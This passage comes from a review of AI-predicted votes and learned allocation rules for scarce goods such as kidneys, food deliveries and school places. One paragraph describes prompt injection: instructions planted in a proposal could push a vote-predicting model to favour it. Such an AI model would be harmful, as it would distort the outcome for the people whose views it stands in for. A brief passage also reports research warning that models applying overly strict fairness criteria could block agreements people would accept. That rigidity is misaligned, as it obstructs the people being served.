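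The figure for consensus distortion may be too pessimistic. Two of the three consultations behind it had fewer hidden votes than proposals. A group's approval of a proposal may then depend on one or two votes, so a single error could change it by 50 or 100 percentage points. Such noise would also hide part of any link between distortion and accuracy. The hit ratio uses far more predictions, and its link with accuracy was even weaker, but it is calculated on the assumption that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who did not. The language model was also small by 2026 standards, so the study doesn't show how well the best available models would do.

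### Do models and people accept the same shares?

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested judgements of fairness by giving seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered for *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025). In each question, four pirates have divided ten items of treasure. The participant plays one of the pirates and learns their own value for each item. Some questions ask whether they find their share acceptable, and others ask whether they want to swap it for another pirate's.

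In one example, the treasure is worth $241 to the participant, and their own share is worth $58. They value the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93. From this participant's point of view, the share passes three of the five main criteria that Han and colleagues tested:

| Criterion | Requirement | The $58 share |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's share | Fails, because another share is worth $93 |
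| Proportionality | Each of the four gets at least a quarter of the total value | Fails, because a quarter is $60.25 |
| Envy-freeness up to one item | Removing one item from the other share would end the envy | Passes, because the $93 share is worth $53 without its diamond |
| Proportionality up to one item | One more item would bring the share up to a quarter | Passes |
| Maximin share | The share is worth as much as the person could guarantee by making four piles and getting the worst | Passes, because the best such division guarantees $57 |

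Proportionality here is about the value of a person's items, while individual proportionality is about how often voters agree with a rule. The next table shows how often people and models accepted a share or declined to swap it. The last three columns include only shares that failed the stricter version of the criterion.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item | Envy-free up to one item |
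|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | under 1% | under 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | under 1% | under 1% | 4% |

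Models and people broadly agreed on which criteria are stricter, but most models accepted far fewer of the shares that pass only the looser criteria than people did. Models' individual answers matched the corresponding person's between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched 61% of the time, so more advanced models were not better at predicting people's answers. Models and people agreed most on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another.

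The preference for envy-freeness partly results from the study's design. Han and colleagues count a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair, but a selfish player with an envy-free share also has no reason to swap. People found 73% of shares acceptable but declined to swap only 31%, so they seem willing to call a share acceptable even if they would trade it for a better one. GPT-5.6 Terra found 30% acceptable and declined to swap 26%, so it rarely accepted a share that it would have traded.

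When a swap would benefit both pirates, people made it 47.5% of the time and the models 80% to 85%. People also made 17% of the possible swaps that would help another pirate but leave themselves worse off, while six of the seven models made none. That 17% appears to be only 7 of 41 possible swaps, and some of the 7 may have been mistakes.

Han and colleagues also used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When shown only their own share, these models mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. A designer could therefore unintentionally change the fairness criterion the models apply by rewording the question. Training on the human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 learned to give the most common answer, and Gemma's accuracy on the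 swap questions fell by more than 40%.

These results concern people's satisfaction with their own share, which may differ from what they would consider fair as outsiders. The experiment also leaves out need and merit, so it can't show how a model would choose between two patients.

### When a model divides the goods itself

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people and models proposed allocations instead of judging their own shares. One example has three items, which the first person values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25. No division is envy-free, because one person must get at most one item and neither values any single item at half of their total of 100. Giving the first person the first and third items produces the greatest total benefit, 80 + 40 = 120. Giving that person only the first item is best for whoever ends up worse off, with benefits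 of 45 and 65.

Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models dividing goods put more weight than people do on total benefit and on using every available mutual gain. In this example, that would favour the 80/40 split. A model that accepted only envy-free divisions would reject every option, although somebody still has to receive the items. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness could block agreements the people involved would accept. They also cite research in which models rarely expressed indecision about moral questions, unlike the people who could choose a coin flip to decide between kidney patients.

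### Adding votes or replacing them

The case for predicting votes is strongest when the alternative is to ignore the people who did not vote. In the bus example, suppose all 60 residents of the centre vote, but only 10 of the 40 on the outskirts do. The library then wins by 45 votes to 25, even though the 30 missing voters all prefer the bus. If a model predicts at least 26 of their votes correctly, the bus wins, as it would have with full turnout. A model can also predict votes on thousands of proposals, more than any participant has time to read, and each extra prediction takes little compute.

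A simpler remedy is to count each vote from the outskirts four times, which would produce the true result, 55 to 45, without guessing how any individual would vote. This works because the ten who voted are typical of their area. If they were not, weighting would give the wrong result, and a model trained on their votes would probably make the same error. Individual predictions are more useful when people in the same group disagree and the model has some of each person's own answers. Designers should therefore test predictions against simple weighting as well as against real votes.

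Letting software fill gaps in the votes can also weaken the check that real votes provide. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) describes language models that estimate how many votes each project would receive in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. If a city used such estimates to keep projects predicted to be unpopular off the ballot, it would not learn whether voters would have supported them. People also change their minds, and the predictions of a model trained on last year's answers would still reflect last year's views.

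Another risk is that language models respond to instructions in the text they read. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies attacks that use such instructions to amplify some opinions or suppress others in online deliberation. Someone could similarly put instructions in a proposal to try to win predicted votes that people would not have given it.

Lequeu and colleagues argue that predictions can only complement consultations that already have broad and representative participation. An organisation that follows this advice could publish real and predicted totals separately, and ask more people whenever the two totals produce different winners. It would still need to consider whether participants had agreed to let a model represent them.

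Language models can also help without casting any votes. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) used them to write allocation rules, then tested the rules on real votes from more than 600 participatory budgets in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. These rules generally produced more total benefit than rules written by people and were similarly fair. A city could test such a rule on its own past votes before adopting it.

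## Does a vote justify using the learned rule?

Even if a learned rule reproduces people's votes almost perfectly, a hospital or charity that uses it still has to tell the people who go without why they should accept the result. One possible answer draws on an argument in political philosophy, considered in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014), that people ought to obey a law because everybody had an equal say in making it. Supporters of learned rules can similarly argue that the people affected had a say, that the designers did not impose their own values, and that anyone can inspect how the votes led to the decision.

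On the practical side, Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that a transparent procedure gives the losers a reason to accept defeat, because they can see how they lost. They add that this reason is not decisive, especially for a minority that keeps losing.

### Having a say and being modelled

The argument that everyone had an equal say applies poorly to WeBuildAI, because three employees held nearly half the votes and the people who eat the food had none. The employees' experience supports the claim that they will decide well, but it doesn't give a client who gets no food an equal say in the decision.

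Participants often have limited influence in such projects. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings instead of letting them make the key design decisions. Researchers with little time or money also used human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people affected.

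Virtual democracy is designed to have models vote in people's place. In the food study, the models of participants who had dropped out still voted. Somebody who agrees to answer survey questions has not necessarily agreed to let a model vote in their name indefinitely. For their consent to mean much, they would need to know what the model decides, see how it votes, and be able to correct or withdraw it. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) proposes "voting avatars" to remedy low participation in online democracy, but lists their autonomy and legal status among the unresolved ethical questions.

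The best argument for letting models vote is that people can't vote on everything. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) argues that direct democracy is too burdensome for large societies with complex laws, and proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate. Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent their voters poorly and that a good model might do better. But they object that such models extrapolate from an old survey and treat people's views as fixed. Citizens who argue with each other sometimes change their minds, and Lazar and Manuali consider this valuable in itself. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that AI representation works better for people who abstain than for voters in general, but calls participation irreplaceable.

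This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Few people would mind if there were no debate about where each tray of bread goes. The stakes are much higher for kidneys, but a transplant programme doesn't need to change its priority weights every day, so people could debate proposed weights and vote on them directly.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the different problem that hardly anyone can follow how an AI system interprets people's words and turns them into numbers. When people cast a vote, they determine for themselves how it counts. This objection is stronger against language models than against scoring vectors. Participants in the food study could at least test two models of themselves and choose one.

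### Whose votes count

*Position* (2026) argues that a system aligned with "aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the budget for collecting answers. This would matter little if everyone had similar views of fairness.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, tested how far those views vary with people's backgrounds. They recruited 1,000 online workers to judge pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that were similar in meaning but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Each person judged 20 pairs and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The table shows the odds that people in one group accepted different treatment, relative to another group:

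| Group | Compared with | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school education | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.56 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 |
| Political independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| White | Non-White | 0.94 (not significant) |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) |

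The paper's text describes younger people as more supportive of equal treatment, but the odds in its table imply the opposite. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had no significant effect on people's own answers but affected their guesses about how the average American would answer.

Most of these differences are modest, but they could reverse a close result. If 52% of graduates accepted different treatment in some case, relative odds of 0.79 would mean that only about 46% of people with a high school education did. But the study concerns content moderation, and the researchers deliberately chose comments that people had disagreed about. It shows that the choice of respondents can matter, but not how much it matters for allocating kidneys or food.

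As a partial remedy, Lerner and colleagues also trained separate models on the answers of different groups and combined their predictions by vote, so that a group with few respondents had as much influence as one with many. For eight of nine groups, this predicted people's judgements significantly better than a single model trained on everyone's answers. For example, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White respondents and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White respondents, where guessing would score 50%. These models predicted what respondents thought the average American would say, because the researchers had too few answers about people's own views.

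Even if every group gets equal weight, the designer must still decide which groups count. In kidney allocation, patients have the most at stake, taxpayers may bear much of the cost, and doctors know the prognosis. Each of these is a reason to choose a different electorate, and the choice could affect the result, as the contrast between Australian patients and online respondents suggested. A programme could ask each group the questions suited to it. Doctors could estimate how much skin cancer in remission shortens a patient's life, and a wider public could judge how much a shorter life expectancy should count.

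### Who sets the options

Designers also influence the result through the questions they ask. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, illustrate this with San Francisco's public schools. In 2011, the district introduced a system that let families rank any of its 72 elementary schools and used an algorithm to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but segregation got worse.

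Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. Families needed a lot of time to research the schools, and those without a car or a convenient school bus had fewer realistic choices. White, economically advantaged parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools, which often had many pupils like their own children. Even if every child had received their first choice, schools would have remained heavily segregated.

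Some families also had no way to express what they wanted most, because they could only rank schools that already existed. A council of African American parents asked the district to create high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still attended schools with too few resources.

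Part of this argument doesn't apply to fairness preferences, because the parents ranked what they wanted for their own children. A parent who wants the most popular school for her daughter may still think the district should share places differently. But the point about fixed options applies to any survey. Someone choosing between two kidney patients can't vote for a campaign to recruit more donors, and someone dividing 100 meal boxes between two shelters can't object that the city should have paid for 200.

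Robertson and Salehi still see value in asking for preferences. They suggest letting families weigh factors such as distance and language programmes, comment on the system's priority categories, and discuss the options before they are settled. They also describe how simulations helped the district reject a proposal that would have favoured local students over those from underserved areas. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* similarly recommends combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, so that communities can help design the models that represent them.

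A wider process takes more time, and some families may be unable to attend. It also can't entirely remove the designers' values. For example, Freedman and colleagues chose to put the number of transplants first, though many people would agree with that choice. Designers can state such choices openly and let others challenge them, but they can't credibly claim to have imposed no values of their own.

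### From what most people choose to what is right

Even a well-chosen electorate with good options can be wrong. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) criticises inferring what a machine ought to do from what people say they would do in the Moral Machine. Their answers are facts about people, and drawing a moral conclusion from them needs an argument. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers treat survey answers as a proxy for moral facts when they use the data to check whether an algorithm acts morally.

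The missing argument could be that satisfying most people's preferences produces the most good. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) replies that people's answers may reflect personal desires or prejudice rather than what does the most good. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives slavery and homophobia as examples of once widely accepted views that most people now reject. It calls a moral model built from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because such a model appeals to the majority without giving anyone a chance to take part or debate.

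These objections refute the claim that a majority's choice is right because the majority made it. They are weaker against the argument that people disagree and no other way of settling the matter is fairer than a vote. Suppose half the public wants to give a kidney to the patient who has waited longest, and the other half to the one who would gain the most years of life. Both views are reasonable, and a hospital has to choose. A vote treats both sides as equals, unlike a committee that follows its own view. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses this defence, which holds that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on values, and warns that such agreement leaves other problems unsolved. For example, a fair vote to prioritise poor neighbourhoods won't help them if the data on poverty are wrong.

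The defence also has limits. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) examines the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, which bases democratic authority on the equal standing of citizens who disagree about justice. On this view, a majority that votes to remove a group's basic rights undermines the equality that gave its vote authority. Authority also weakens when the same minority always loses, as it can under the averaged scoring vectors that Feffer and colleagues studied. A vote could therefore settle how much waiting time should count compared with years gained, but it could not justify denying kidneys to members of one religion.

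Designers therefore need some way to examine votes before using them. *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019) proposes screening preferences for bias and using them only to the degree that they match major ethical theories. Taken literally, this leaves the public little to decide, since a preference counts only when philosophers could already have recommended it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) gives the public a larger role. It treats public attitudes as one input to a deliberation aimed at finding a policy consistent with both those attitudes and competing ethical principles, and it proposes giving the attitudes much more weight where people reasonably disagree.

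Such an examination could involve working out why Freedman and colleagues' respondents gave heavy drinkers low priority. Respondents may have thought that heavy drinkers would benefit less from a transplant or were partly to blame for their illness. In the first case, the programme should use doctors' estimates instead of respondents' guesses. In the second, it has to decide whether blame should affect treatment at all. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu discuss this question of personal responsibility for health and argue that referendums often fail to capture the reasons behind people's preferences. Pairwise comparisons have the same weakness, because they show that respondents penalised drinking but not why.

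### What the law forbids

A vote cannot waive legal limits on how organs are allocated. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* (Lebret, 2023) sets out the main European rules. A Council of Europe treaty on transplantation requires the states that have joined it to allocate organs by "transparent, objective and duly justified rules according to medical criteria". A penalty for drinking would be hard to defend under this treaty if it rested only on disapproval.

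The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. The European Court of Human Rights has extended the list to disability, medical conditions and, to some extent, age. Using two of the three attributes in Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, age and other health problems, could therefore lead to a legal challenge. Using the third might too, if a court regarded alcohol dependence as a medical condition.

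A challenge might fail. The court is less strict about differences in treatment based on age than about those based on race or sex, and it asks whether the patients' situations are comparable and whether there is a good reason to treat them differently. It also gives states wide freedom to divide scarce resources. In *Pentiacova and others v. Moldova*, for example, it rejected a complaint about insufficient public funding for dialysis.

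A rule can also break the law without mentioning a protected characteristic. Suppose voters give lower priority to patients with high blood pressure, and the condition is twice as common in one ethnic group. This could be indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Lebret explains that European law doesn't require intent to discriminate. The designers therefore couldn't defend the rule just by showing that they had copied the voters' preferences in good faith.

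EU directives also prohibit racial and sex discrimination in healthcare. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers age and disability too, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law, and organ allocation is largely a national matter. European courts have not formally recognised discrimination that arises only from a combination of characteristics. For example, a learned rule might treat women and older people acceptably on average but still disadvantage older women.

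The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example when national law authorises the decision, but requires safeguards. Involving a human does not always avoid the restriction. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction might also apply if a doctor approves whichever patient the software ranks first. Decisions about which food pantry gets a delivery mostly fall outside it because it protects individuals, not organisations. The EU's newer AI Act treats some systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare as high-risk, but its main duties for such systems did not yet apply in October 2026.

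In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. How far this covers neutral rules with unequal effects is disputed. Federal regulations also require organ allocation policies to follow sound medical judgement. Some uses of age are still allowed, since US kidney rules use it to help estimate how long an adult would live after a transplant. A preference for the young based only on a public vote would be harder to justify. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the EU's restriction on automated decisions.

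### Explanation, appeal and revision

A person refused a resource can inspect some learned rules much more easily than others. With Freedman and colleagues' scores, a hospital could tell a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks that he scored 0.070 and would have scored 1.000 at 30. This explains the result but does not justify giving age so much weight. Virtual democracy is harder to explain, since an organisation may lose only because a third one was on the ballot. Lazar and Manuali consider language models harder still. Unlike an ordinary voting rule, which is a formula anyone can check, a language model combines people's views in a way that nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce.

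Even a good explanation might not persuade people who lose the vote. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 people vote on three employment policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told all of them that each decision had gone against them. Before hearing the result, about half explored a chart of other people's predicted positions and could listen to those people describe their experiences. This group trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations among those who had not given an interview about their own views and by an estimated 0.18 or so among those who had. The researchers suggest that people who gave interviews felt more invested and so reacted more negatively to losing. Viewing the chart did not noticeably change people's support for the policies.

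The experiment also shows why trust is a poor test of legitimacy. The researchers invented the results and chose which profiles each person saw so that predicted support matched the announced defeat. The chart therefore increased people's trust in a process that ignored their votes. A hospital could likewise make a biased rule more acceptable with sympathetic stories from other patients.

People also need the power to change a decision. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) uses the term "procedural standing" for people's ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system, including decisions about the categories it uses. Fulay and colleagues' tool gave participants a small part of this by letting them reject the model's prediction of their own view. A patient should also be able to correct a record that lists five drinks a day instead of one, and to argue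 that drinking should not count at all. Unlike correcting one patient's record, removing drinking as a factor would change the rule for everyone, so no single official should decide it.

Patients would also need to see and challenge their scores while they are still waiting for a kidney, because a hospital can't take one back after the transplant. Appeals to a charity can come later, since it can make up for a mistaken refusal with the next delivery.

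Finally, somebody must be able to replace the rule when it fails or when people's views change. San Francisco's school board voted in 2018 to redesign the assignment system, seven years after introducing it. The district had found that the algorithm failed to produce diverse classrooms and fair access, largely because families' rankings were segregated by race and income. Satisfying those rankings more efficiently would not have solved the problem, so the board had to reconsider the rule.
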